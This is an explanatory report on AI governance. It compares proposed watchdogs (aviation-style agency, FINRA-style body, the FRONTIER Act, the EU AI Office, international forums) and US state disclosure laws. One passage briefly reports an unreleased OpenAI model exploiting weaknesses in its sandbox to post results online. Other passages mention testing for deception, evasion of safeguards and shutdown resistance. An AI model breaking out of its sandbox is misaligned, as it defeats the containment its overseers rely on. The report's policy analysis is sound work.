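# Independent oversight and legislative foresight in the governance of AI

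## The problem that watchdogs and forward-looking laws are meant to solve

AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and the few companies that train them, called frontier developers. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies still make most decisions about a new model themselves, including which dangers to test for and when to release it.

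Governments have begun to regulate AI. The European Union enacted its AI Act in 2024. In the United States, federal legislation has largely stalled and the states have acted first. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) reports that, as of early December 2026, California and New York require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, and an Illinois law will soon require developers to hire independent auditors.

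Legislatures ordinarily wait for a problem to appear and then pass a law about it. Independent watchdogs and legislative foresight both respond to weaknesses in this approach. An independent watchdog is a body that monitors AI developers on the public's behalf. Legislative foresight is organised work, by or for a legislature, to anticipate developments and write laws that will still fit them.

### Why ordinary lawmaking struggles

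Developers know far more about their models than outsiders do. In 2026, four researchers from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much its models were speeding up its research. They saw test scores for three internal models that were better than any the public had seen. Their best guess was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI helping to build better AI).

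Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of its reasoning. The report discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the material could help rival developers go faster, which may well be true. No law gave METR a right of access to the company. As Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out, outside researchers' access depends on company policy.

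The people a technology harms may also have no vote on it, because they are children, live abroad or have not been born. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on four decades of environmental and safety regulation, describes the usual pattern: an innovation's benefits come soon and go to identifiable people, while its harms come late and spread widely. In its clearest example, fishing, nobody knows exactly how large a catch a stock can bear, and officials are under political pressure to allow the larger catch from people fishing now, while the future generations who would inherit the depleted stock cannot lobby or vote. With AI, the people without a vote may be alive today, since a pathogen designed with a model's help would spread beyond the country whose legislature oversaw the developer.

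Elections also encourage political short-termism, the tendency of governments to prefer results that voters will notice before the next election to larger benefits that arrive after it. Members of the US Congress proposed 221 AI bills in 2024, according to a count cited in *Legislatures and Legislation in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Bar-Siman-Tov, 2025), but passed very few. The prospects for AI legislation changed after the midterm elections of November 2026. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that voters had made their unhappiness about AI plain, and that Democrats, who take control of both chambers in January 2027, appear to be taking it seriously. Electoral pressure can therefore produce law as well as delay it, but it responds to concerns voters already have. American privacy law developed in much the same way.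 A federal advisory committee recommended a general code for personal data in 1973, but Congress applied it only to federal agencies. A law protecting video rental records followed in 1988, after a reporter obtained the rental history of a Supreme Court nominee. Ramzanali and Lenhart attribute much of that history to a bipartisan turn towards deregulation, so the electoral calendar is at most part of the explanation.

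AI can also change faster than legislators can write laws for it. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act listed the AI techniques it would cover, but left out generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, because policymakers were not yet thinking about it. Bar-Siman-Tov writes that by the time the legislators finished, generative AI dominated the discussion. The European Parliament had by then rejected an exhaustive list, and the final Act defines AI by what a system does. The EU avoided passing an outdated law partly because the process was slow enough that generative AI became prominent before the vote.

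### The Collingridge dilemma and the pacing problem

Collingridge (1980), in *The social control of technology*, described part of this problem as a "dilemma of control" long before modern AI. Early in a technology's life, society can still change its course easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. Later the effects are plain, but by then "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Control becomes harder because companies, workers and customers arrange their affairs around the technology and acquire an interest in keeping it as it is. Collingridge's main examples were nuclear power, air and water pollution, and the history of the car.

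The pacing problem is a simpler complaint about speed. The encyclopedia article *Collingridge dilemma* gives the usual statement of it, that technology changes exponentially while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. The problem differs from Collingridge's dilemma, although the policy analyst Adam Thierer treats the two as nearly the same. A legislature that could pass a law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma because it would not know what the law should say.

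Genus and Stirling's main complaint is that people cite Collingridge's dilemma more often than they read his proposals for dealing with it. He wanted decisions that people could easily correct once they turned out wrong, rather than a reliance on better prediction. That meant keeping several technical options open, building many small units instead of a few enormous ones, designing systems that tolerate mistakes, and having experts who are less attached to their own forecasts.

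The record also does not support the dilemma in its bleakest form. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts civil aviation and, more controversially, civilian nuclear power as successes, although engineers could not fully calculate the risks of either in advance. In both, a limited number of competent organisations ran fairly standard equipment and built layers of precaution into machines, procedures and training. Regulators have also done well where the technology was new but the way it caused harm was familiar, as with exhaust fumes from a new engine. They have done worse with "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined technological capabilities". General-purpose AI fits that description well, though it shares one helpful feature with aviation, which is that few organisations can build the most powerful systems.

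### How fast AI moves, and how fast law does

METR's best-known measure of AI progress is the 50% time horizon, which Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) defined as the time humans typically take to do tasks that an AI model completes half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR (2026) estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software.

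The European Commission published its draft AI Act in April 2021. The Act entered into force a little over 39 months later, in August 2024, and many of its duties began to apply only after that. California was much quicker. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 53, the state's transparency law for frontier developers, in January 2025, and it took effect twelve months later, on 1 January 2026. That figure somewhat understates how long the process took, because Wiener had introduced a stricter bill, SB 1047, in February 2024 and the governor had vetoed it.

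Even at the old pace of doubling every seven months, the length of tasks AI could handle doubled between five and six times while the EU made its law, growing roughly fiftyfold. At the newer pace, it would grow about tenfold during a process as quick as SB 53's.

These multiples describe test tasks with clear right answers, and real work is messier. The technology writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks than extrapolations from METR's chart imply. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) does give a more sober picture. The company estimates that in October 2026 its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. This is a good objection to forecasts of imminent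 superintelligence, but it gives less reason to think that legislation can keep up. The success rate on the two-to-four-hour tasks had been 23% in March, so it doubled in seven months, well under the time that the faster of the two laws needed.

### Amodei's argument about timing

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, uses the dilemma to explain his company's lobbying. He writes that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already thought future models might help someone make biological weapons or might act dangerously on their own, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A detailed law written then would probably have required a lot of useless paperwork and missed the main risks. Anthropic therefore backed transparency laws, which make developers disclose their safety procedures and test results and report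 serious incidents. The disclosures would show where the risks lay, so that legislators could then target them.

By June 2026 Amodei thought that point had come. His chief evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed people responsible for banks and infrastructure. He wanted qualified third parties to test every model above a set amount of training computation for four dangers: cyberattack, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government would have the power to block a model that failed. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, goes further, proposing legal speed limits on AI that improves itself.

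This reasoning is sound up to a point, but waiting until the risks are clear is safe only if control is still practical by then, which Collingridge doubted. Amodei himself worries that current policy proposals are at least a year behind the technology. Opponents of regulation have also had time to organise. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Amodei is also an interested party. According to Ramzanali and Lenhart, a leaked bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers would have displaced state disclosure laws and set so high a standard for blocking a dangerous model that critics doubted anyone would ever meet it. Anthropic has since promised to rewrite parts of the bill.

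### The case against early rules, and the case for them

Those who want to hold off on such laws have reasons beyond commercial interest. Their oldest argument, from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that knowledge about costs and trade-offs is scattered among the people who do the work, and a central authority cannot gather enough of it to decide well. Anthropic's experience supports this. Amodei reports that when the company writes itself a fixed list of safety requirements for future models, a very likely outcome is that items of little importance take up 95% of the compliance effort while some of the largest risks are missing from the list. A company can rewrite its list in an afternoon, but a legislature may need years to amend a law. Procedures meant to guide decisions in advance also tend to decay into paperwork, as many technology assessments and environmental impact assessments did.

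Delay also harms people. A new drug typically takes seven or eight years to pass through the American or European approval system, and patients who die waiting for a treatment are as absent from the debate as future generations are. People can also fear the wrong danger. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 killed about 35 people at the time and will eventually kill an estimated 4,000 more through cancer, while pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed about 13,200 people in 2010 alone. A society that regulated each technology according to how much people dreaded it would have restricted nuclear power more tightly than coal, even though coal was the deadlier of the two.

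One reason to act early is that some harms from AI may be irreversible. Rules on car pollution came only after millions of dirty cars were on the road, which was tolerable because the air recovers. *Social Control of Technological Risks* counts this catch-up pattern as a success only where nature can recover and nothing collapses suddenly or permanently. An engineered epidemic or an AI system beyond its developer's control might not leave time for a second attempt. More is also known about the risks than sceptics suggest. Experts understand how a pathogen spreads and what happens when an intruder shuts down a hospital's computers, even though nobody can say what next year's model will do. Waiting does not by itself produce knowledge when AI companies hold the evidence and can decline to share it. OpenAI itself says that laboratories should have to track and publish signs that AI is speeding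 up AI research.

The two camps disagree mostly about whether it would be worse to regulate the wrong thing or to regulate too late. The argument for regulating early is strong when a mistaken rule would be easy to undo and the harm would not. Reporting duties pass that test fairly easily. Detailed technical requirements mostly fail it if they are written into a law that only the legislature can amend. Compulsory testing before release falls somewhere in between, depending on who can change the tests.

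### Laws, rules and the bodies that apply them

How easy a rule is to correct depends on its legal form. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and usually only another statute can change it. In delegated rulemaking, a statute gives a government agency the power to set binding details, which the agency can then amend without a new vote in the legislature. Legislatures do much of their own work in committees, small groups of members who examine bills, question witnesses and publish reports. Committee reports in the US Congress mentioned AI 136 times in 2023 and 2024, 84% more than in the previous two years.

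According to Bar-Siman-Tov, the legal scholars Stanley Greenstein and Mauro Zamboni think the EU spread these tasks too widely across detailed legislation, public agencies and private standard-setters. They would give most of the work to one dedicated EU agency. That would make the rules easier to update, but it would also move more decisions away from elected officials.

A "watchdog" is any body that monitors developers for the public, whether or not it can give orders. METR, for example, does some of this work without legal powers. A regulator is a watchdog that can make rules, grant licences, impose penalties or forbid something, as the US Federal Aviation Administration can with aircraft. An auditor has the narrower task of checking from outside whether a developer does what the law or its own published framework requires. An evaluation instead tests what the model itself can do or tends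 to do. A foresight body, such as the Committee for the Future in Finland's parliament, studies what may be coming so that legislators can prepare, and has no power over companies.

Together these bodies have five jobs. They must learn what developers are doing, judge whether it is acceptable, act when it is not, anticipate systems that do not yet exist, and revise the law as those systems arrive. Watchdogs and auditors do most of the learning and judging, but only a regulator or a court can compel a company to change course. Foresight bodies anticipate new systems, and legislatures and the agencies they empower revise the law. A body that does one job well may still achieve little if nobody does the next. METR, for example, learned a good deal at Anthropic and reached a judgement, but it could not show the public most of its evidence or require the company to act on its findings.

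## Proposed forms of AI watchdog

Proposals for an AI watchdog differ over who tests a new model and when, who decides whether the public gets it, who pays for the work and where the developer can appeal. Suppose, for example, that an American company finishes training a model in January, using 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and plans to release it in March. The company's own tests suggest that the model can find and exploit flaws in hospital and bank software better than anything already on sale.

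In the United States, an AI company publishes what California and New York require, then decides for itself whether to release a model. It can also volunteer for a federal review under President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, which lets officials examine new frontier models 30 days before release. Senator Mark Warner called the order "watered-down", while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent defended it as a good balance between innovation and safety, according to FedScoop's *Treasury's Bessent backs Trump's AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026).

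Officials have also intervened without a settled procedure. In June, US export controls led Anthropic to switch off two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, temporarily. OpenAI significantly changed another model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies thought the interventions excessive. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the administration began considering a more formal system shortly after Silicon Valley complained. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* notes that the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each published their own proposal over roughly the same five weeks.

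### An aviation-style safety agency

Amodei wants something like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify an airliner's design before the plane carries passengers. The imaginary company would have to submit its model to outside testers before March. The government could forbid the release if the testers found that the model made serious cyberattacks much easier, or reverse the release if the danger was discovered later.

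Amodei would accept testing by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. He calls the private version "regulatory markets". Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, treats such markets as part of the legal infrastructure that AI needs, alongside registers of frontier models. Under Amodei's proposal, the government could use its blocking power only against the four dangers he lists, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. His essay leaves open who would hear appeals and pay for the tests.

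The comparison with aviation is weakest on measurement. Aircraft inspectors can draw on decades of crash investigations and agreed engineering standards, while AI testers have far less to go on. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations piece whose writers include former AI officials from the National Security Agency and the federal standards institute, points out that models quickly outgrow their tests and that a certificate may be a poor guide to a system that changes afterwards. An agency could therefore have full power to block a model without knowing whether it should.

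A public agency also depends on the government of the day. The US Commerce Department already has a small testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The administration replaced its original choice of director because he had once worked for Anthropic. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the next director resigned in July 2026 after about three months. Such turnover would be a serious problem at an agency that, like the FAA, had to decide whether a product was safe to use.

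Some members of Congress want stronger controls than Amodei does. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes a proposal by Jayapal, a Democrat, to make the company itself obtain a federal charter. Congress would have to approve the charter of any AI company worth $1 billion or more, and a new National AI Charter Authority would approve smaller ones. Charters would need reapproval every ten years, and their fees would fund the authority. If the imaginary model counted as high-risk, it would be tested in an isolated government facility and need federal approval before release. Federal inspectors could later shut it down by direct order.

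Jayapal's plan goes well beyond safety testing. It would bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, and it would put union and public-interest representatives on company boards. Its licensing scheme is modeled on bank licensing. But a federal agency charters national banks, whereas Jayapal would have Congress vote on each of the largest AI companies. Congress seems a poor choice to issue licenses because it has passed so few AI bills, and every vote would attract lobbyists. Jayapal released the plan as a framework on 1 October 2026 and had not introduced it as a bill by 28 November. It does not yet define an "AI company".

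Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. The imaginary company might therefore have to stop work before anyone tested its model. The bill's scope depends largely on its definition of superintelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the criteria include the ability to accelerate AI research, enter secured systems without authorisation, and keep running when a human tries to shut the system down.

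If meeting any one criterion were enough, some existing models would probably qualify. METR's researchers have found that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, and Kahn describes an unreleased OpenAI model that spent an hour finding and exploiting weaknesses in its sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, to post its results online. If a model had to meet every criterion, the ban would cover far fewer systems and might take effect only after a developer had built a model that resisted being switched off. The pause would create pressure to set up an agency, but it would also give opponents of AI a reason to delay one.

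### An industry-funded body like FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. It is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members under a public agency's supervision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, supervises FINRA.

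A firm that deals in securities with the public generally has to join FINRA, which reports more than 3,200 member firms with 630,000 registered people working for them. Members' fees pay for most of its work. It writes rules that generally need SEC approval, inspects members, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal inside the organisation, then to the SEC, and then to a federal appeals court. Governors who represent the public must outnumber those from the industry.

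The term "self-regulation" is slightly misleading, because Congress expanded the SEC's control over self-regulatory bodies in 1975. The Cato Institute (2026) says the agency moved "from holding the shotgun behind the door to standing in the room". Defenders of the arrangement value its speed. Cook (2023), then FINRA's chief executive, told Congress that self-regulation allows the organisation to adapt its oversight to rapidly changing markets.

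In *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, Thomas (2026) recalls proposing a federally supervised self-regulatory organization for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in a policy framework in June. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, set out his own version on 14 July in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He calls for a standards body funded mostly by industry, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board.

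Under his plan, the imaginary model would count as frontier-class if it scored highly enough on a set of benchmarks, however much computation went into it. The company would voluntarily lend it to the standards body up to 30 days before release, so probably in February. The body would work with federal agencies and national laboratories to test it for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and for signs that it deceives people or evades its safeguards. Staff would revise the tests perhaps every quarter. They would consult the developers at first, but later write secret tests so that companies could not train their models to pass.

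If the imaginary model did badly, the company could still release it in March. Hassabis would require models to pass the tests to enter the US market once the testing method had been shown to work, but he does not say when that would be or who would decide. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio accepts the practical case for starting with voluntary testing, but told Kahn's readers that the plan lacked "a clear and precise roadmap" to a compulsory system. Without one, a company has an incentive to keep finding faults in the tests to delay the requirement.

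Senator Elizabeth Warren says FINRA favours the brokerages that fund it over small investors. One of its former enforcement chiefs thinks some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. In its first year with the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted", FINRA labelled none, although SLCG Economic Consulting, which advises lawyers in securities cases, counted at least 13 that deserved it.

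Brokers also complain about FINRA. The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA* quotes an executive who believes that advisers and brokers would all rather report to the SEC, because it has fewer rules. Katten's *Financial Markets And Funds Quick Take* (2026) notes that an outside review published in June 2026 made 24 recommendations, including some that would make enforcement fairer to the firms under investigation. These complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that FINRA simply does what its members want. But it may be strict about procedure and still go easy on its largest members. If so, a similar body for AI might go easy on all its members, since all of them would be large.

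The number of members also affects a watchdog's independence. FINRA spreads its costs over thousands of firms, so it doesn't depend on any one of them for funding. A frontier AI body might have half a dozen members, each supplying a large share of its budget and employing many of the people qualified to work there. The Council on Foreign Relations compares this arrangement with the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. The Council would let industry pay for shared testing equipment but have neutral funders pay for defining what "safe" means.

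Steele (2026) draws a similar lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*. He thinks an SRO could do part of the work of regulating AI but never all of it, and he worries about rules that would entrench a few incumbents and their investors. His reading of the example is fair, since FINRA works only because the SEC oversees it. Witnesses at a March 2026 House hearing generally agreed that FINRA should stay independent but that the SEC should supervise it more closely, according to ThinkAdvisor's *FINRA's Rulebook Revamp Takes a Beating at House Hearing* (2026).

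Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, warns that people who see an unreleased model could use information investors don't have to trade shares in its developer or its rivals. The group was writing about the federal review in Trump's executive order, but Hassabis's body would have the same 30 days and create the same risk. Better Markets wants trading restrictions on everyone with access, and thinks any review must be independent of the developers and have enough money to keep up with them. In October it addressed the Hassabis plan directly in a fact sheet that Targeted News Service circulated under the title *A FINRA for AI? Be Careful What You Wish For*.

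Self-regulation also faces legal obstacles. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. By the same reasoning, a private AI body that refused to approve a model might need a federal official to confirm the refusal before it could keep the model off the market. That step would reduce the speed that makes a self-regulatory organization attractive.

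*Governing AI Without Agencies*, a legal article on self-regulatory organizations for AI, identifies competition law as the main limit on what such bodies can do. Hassabis suggests that his proposed body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories if the danger became serious enough, but rivals that agree to hold back their products could be treated as a cartel unless a statute protects them.

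The White House has considered this form of watchdog but does not appear to have adopted it. Bessent helped draw up a plan for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and in July 2026 Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it. At that point Trump had not seen the plan, and nobody had settled how to fund the body or what tests it would run. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) still described the plan as reportedly under consideration on 3 September. Later that month Bessent told a House committee that the administration had spent six months on an AI framework, but he did not seem ready to give the industry its own regulator. "We can't let these large labs have regulatory capture," he said, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry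 it regulates.

### A federal official and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would give a new federal official the power to make rules and would have private firms do most of the checking. The official, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would keep a register of developers, receive reports of safety incidents and license independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that judge whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes three tiers of developer, each with all the duties of the tiers below it:

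| Tier | Who is in it | Main added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities and risks; report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly independent audit |
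| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

If the imaginary company belonged to the top tier, its IVO could examine records and unredacted test results at any time, including during the model's training. The IVO would ask whether the company had reduced the risk of catastrophe enough that the model's expected benefits outweighed it. A catastrophe here means at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident.

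The company could release the model in March without anyone's approval, and would publish its report on the model before or at launch. If the IVO concluded that a catastrophe was imminent, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model by emergency order. The company could then demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could appeal to the federal courts in Washington.

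The bill has the most carefully worked-out appeal route of any American proposal, and it gives the government less control over an ordinary release than Amodei would. A model that looked dangerous, but not imminently so, could go on sale while its developer and verifier argued about whether the safeguards were adequate.

The tiers also have gaps. They depend on revenue as well as spending, so a company that had spent $20 billion on a model but sold almost nothing would avoid both the yearly audit and the IVO. A very capable model that was cheap to train could avoid them too. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American systems. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them, even though the cost of training a model to a given level of ability has tended to fall.

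Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republicans and three Democrats as sponsors, among them Lori Trahan of Massachusetts. By 18 November the bill had 11 co-sponsors, according to Crowell & Moring, who expect frontier model safety to be on the next Congress's agenda. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters would have to reintroduce it. The bill would also block some state laws on the same subjects, so it may lose votes from members who like those laws.

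### One AI regulator, or better-equipped existing ones

The American proposals mostly concern disasters. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of both Houses of Parliament, began with harms to individuals, such as discrimination, intrusive surveillance and decisions that people cannot challenge. Its report of 14 September 2026 recommends a single AI oversight body with statutory powers. The main reason, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, is that British law that could cover AI applies mostly when someone puts a system to use, so responsibility falls on users more than on designers, and no regulator can test a system before release or block its release.

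Under the committee's plan, the imaginary company would have to submit its model to the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. The institute currently has no statutory powers and relies on developers' cooperation. The new oversight body could block the launch if it found unacceptable risks, or order the model off the market later. It would also approve high-risk uses in advance, write compulsory codes of practice and order remedies for individuals who could not afford to go to court, as Mondaq reports. The committee would ban the development of very powerful systems that might escape human control.

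These recommendations do not bind the government, and only an Act of Parliament could create the new body. Not every witness thought the body was necessary. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

South Africa has also debated whether AI oversight needs new institutions. In a draft policy, communications minister Solly Malatsi proposed an AI regulatory authority, an ethics board, a commission and an ombud. He had to withdraw the draft in April 2026 after readers found that it contained fictitious AI-generated references. Khusela Sangoni-Diko, who chairs the parliamentary committee on communications, opposes the new bodies. She would give the existing communications, competition and consumer regulators new tools and coordinate them through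 a forum, TimesLIVE reports. Other critics say that new institutions would duplicate work and burden small companies.

Existing regulators can do a lot about familiar kinds of harm caused by AI, without a new AI agency. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general obtained a $2.5 million settlement from Earnest Operations, a student-loan company whose AI lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. But regulators with enough authority may choose not to use it. Better Markets points out that American banking regulators' April 2026 guidance on managing model risk left out generative AI and AI agents because these technologies were new and changing quickly.

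The South African approach makes sense for a country that mainly buys AI from abroad and has limited money for new institutions, but it would do little about the hypothetical model. A consumer regulator could act after a bank had deployed the model badly, but would probably lack the staff to test its hacking capabilities in February or the authority to stop an American company from releasing it in March. The British plan addresses this by making one body responsible for both lending decisions and potential superintelligence, at the risk that neither gets enough attention.

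### The European Union's AI Office

The European Union already has a working institution of this kind, the AI Office, which supervises the companies that make general-purpose models. The office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Under the AI Act as adopted in 2024, national authorities police most specific uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A scientific panel of independent experts advises the AI Office and can send it a formal alert about a model that seems dangerous.

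The imaginary model would easily exceed the Act's compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations, above which the law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk". The company would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it would. It would then have to test the model itself, reduce the risks it found and report serious incidents. It would not need permission to release the model in Europe. The AI Office could demand documents, test the model or appoint outside experts to do so, and the Commission could order the company to restrict or withdraw it. The company could challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's courts. It would pay for its own testing, while the EU's budget funds the AI Office.

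The Commission's power to fine these companies began only on 2 August 2026, a year after their duties did, so there is little record to judge. On paper, the AI Office has a legal right to see evidence, which METR lacked at Anthropic. But the Office is part of the Commission, which also promotes Europe's AI industry and negotiates trade with the United States, where most frontier developers are based. Either task could make it reluctant to confront a developer. A dedicated EU agency, such as Greenstein and Zamboni favour, could be less exposed to those pressures.

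### International bodies

A national watchdog can control what companies sell in its own market but, as Kahn points out, it cannot stop another country from building a dangerous model for military use, which would not need American customers. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, therefore uses the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as his example. Its inspectors check that countries are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. According to Axios, Altman proposed in the *Financial Times* an American-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries and companies that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

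Altman's forum would probably affect the imaginary company before February, because it would set the standards the model had to meet and decide which countries could have the model. The IAEA leaves the licensing of power stations to national regulators, so a close copy of it would still need a body like Amodei's or Hassabis's to make the March decision.

Access to frontier models would be a strong incentive for countries that have none of their own, but a weaker one for China, which makes models nearly as good. The Council on Foreign Relations expects American allies in Europe and Asia to hesitate to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards. A US-led forum could meet the same resistance even if governments paid for it.

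In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created a much milder watchdog, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, it assesses published research, and it reports each year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel cannot demand the imaginary company's test results or delay the release of its model. It can give governments, including those too poor to run a testing institute, a shared account of the evidence, but it may know little about an unreleased model unless the developer chooses to publish.

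### The forms compared

The table shows who would test the imaginary model under each arrangement, who could stop its release, and what a country would give up by choosing that arrangement.

| Form | Who tests the model, and when | Who can stop the release | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety agency (Amodei) | A public agency or authorised private testers, before release | The government | Strong power to block a dangerous model, but no settled science for deciding which models are dangerous |
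| Charter authority (Jayapal) | Government facilities, before release of high-risk systems | Federal officials | Control over the company as well as the model, but the largest firms' right to operate depends on votes in Congress |
| Pause until an agency exists (Sanders and Casar) | A future agency | The ban itself | Time to prepare, but useful work stops along with dangerous work |
| Industry-funded SRO (Hassabis) | The standards body, up to 30 days before release | Nobody at first; later the standards body | Speed and expertise, but reliance on the companies under review |
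| Federal official and licensed verifiers (FRONTIER Act) | An IVO, continuously, for the largest developers | The Secretary of Commerce, in an emergency | Early access and little delay, but no approval before an ordinary release |
| Single statutory regulator (Joint Committee on Human Rights) | The AI Security Institute and the new regulator, before release | The new regulator | One body sees every kind of harm, but it may spread its attention too thinly |
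| Existing regulators (Sangoni-Diko) | Usually nobody before release | Usually nobody; regulators act on particular uses | Cheap and quick to start, but poorly suited to frontier models |
| EU AI Office | The developer, with the AI Office able to run its own tests | The European Commission | Legal access to evidence, but enforcement sits inside a political institution |
| IAEA-style forum (Altman) | Bodies working to the forum's standards | The forum, through access to models and markets | Reach across borders, but countries with their own models have less reason to join |
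| UN scientific panel | Nobody; the panel reviews published evidence | Nobody | Wide international membership, but no power over developers |

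## How an overseer learns what AI companies are doing

Any overseer depends on others for information about a model. The developer can publish documents and report incidents, outside testers can examine the model, and employees can report concerns. Journalists and campaigners rely mostly on what these sources disclose. The US states of California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring frontier developers to publish documents and report incidents. As of early December 2026, only California's law is in force. The other two take effect on 1 January 2027.

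### Safety frameworks and model reports

The three laws share much of their wording, most of which comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that late amendments brought it closer to California's law. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July, according to ISACo's *Governor Pritzker Signs Artificial Intelligence Safety Legislation* (2026).

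Each law requires a large developer to publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. As in the FRONTIER Act, a catastrophe means roughly 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. Harm on this scale counts only if the model helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escaped its developer's or user's control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model has become dangerous and how it protects the model's weights, the numbers set during training that a thief would need to copy the model.

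The company decides what to commit to in its framework, and the law requires it to keep those commitments. This makes the duty easy to adapt to new models, but a company that commits to little has few obligations. The company can also weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

A developer must publish a report on each new model by the day of release. Much of the required content is routine, such as the languages the model supports. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved, if at all.

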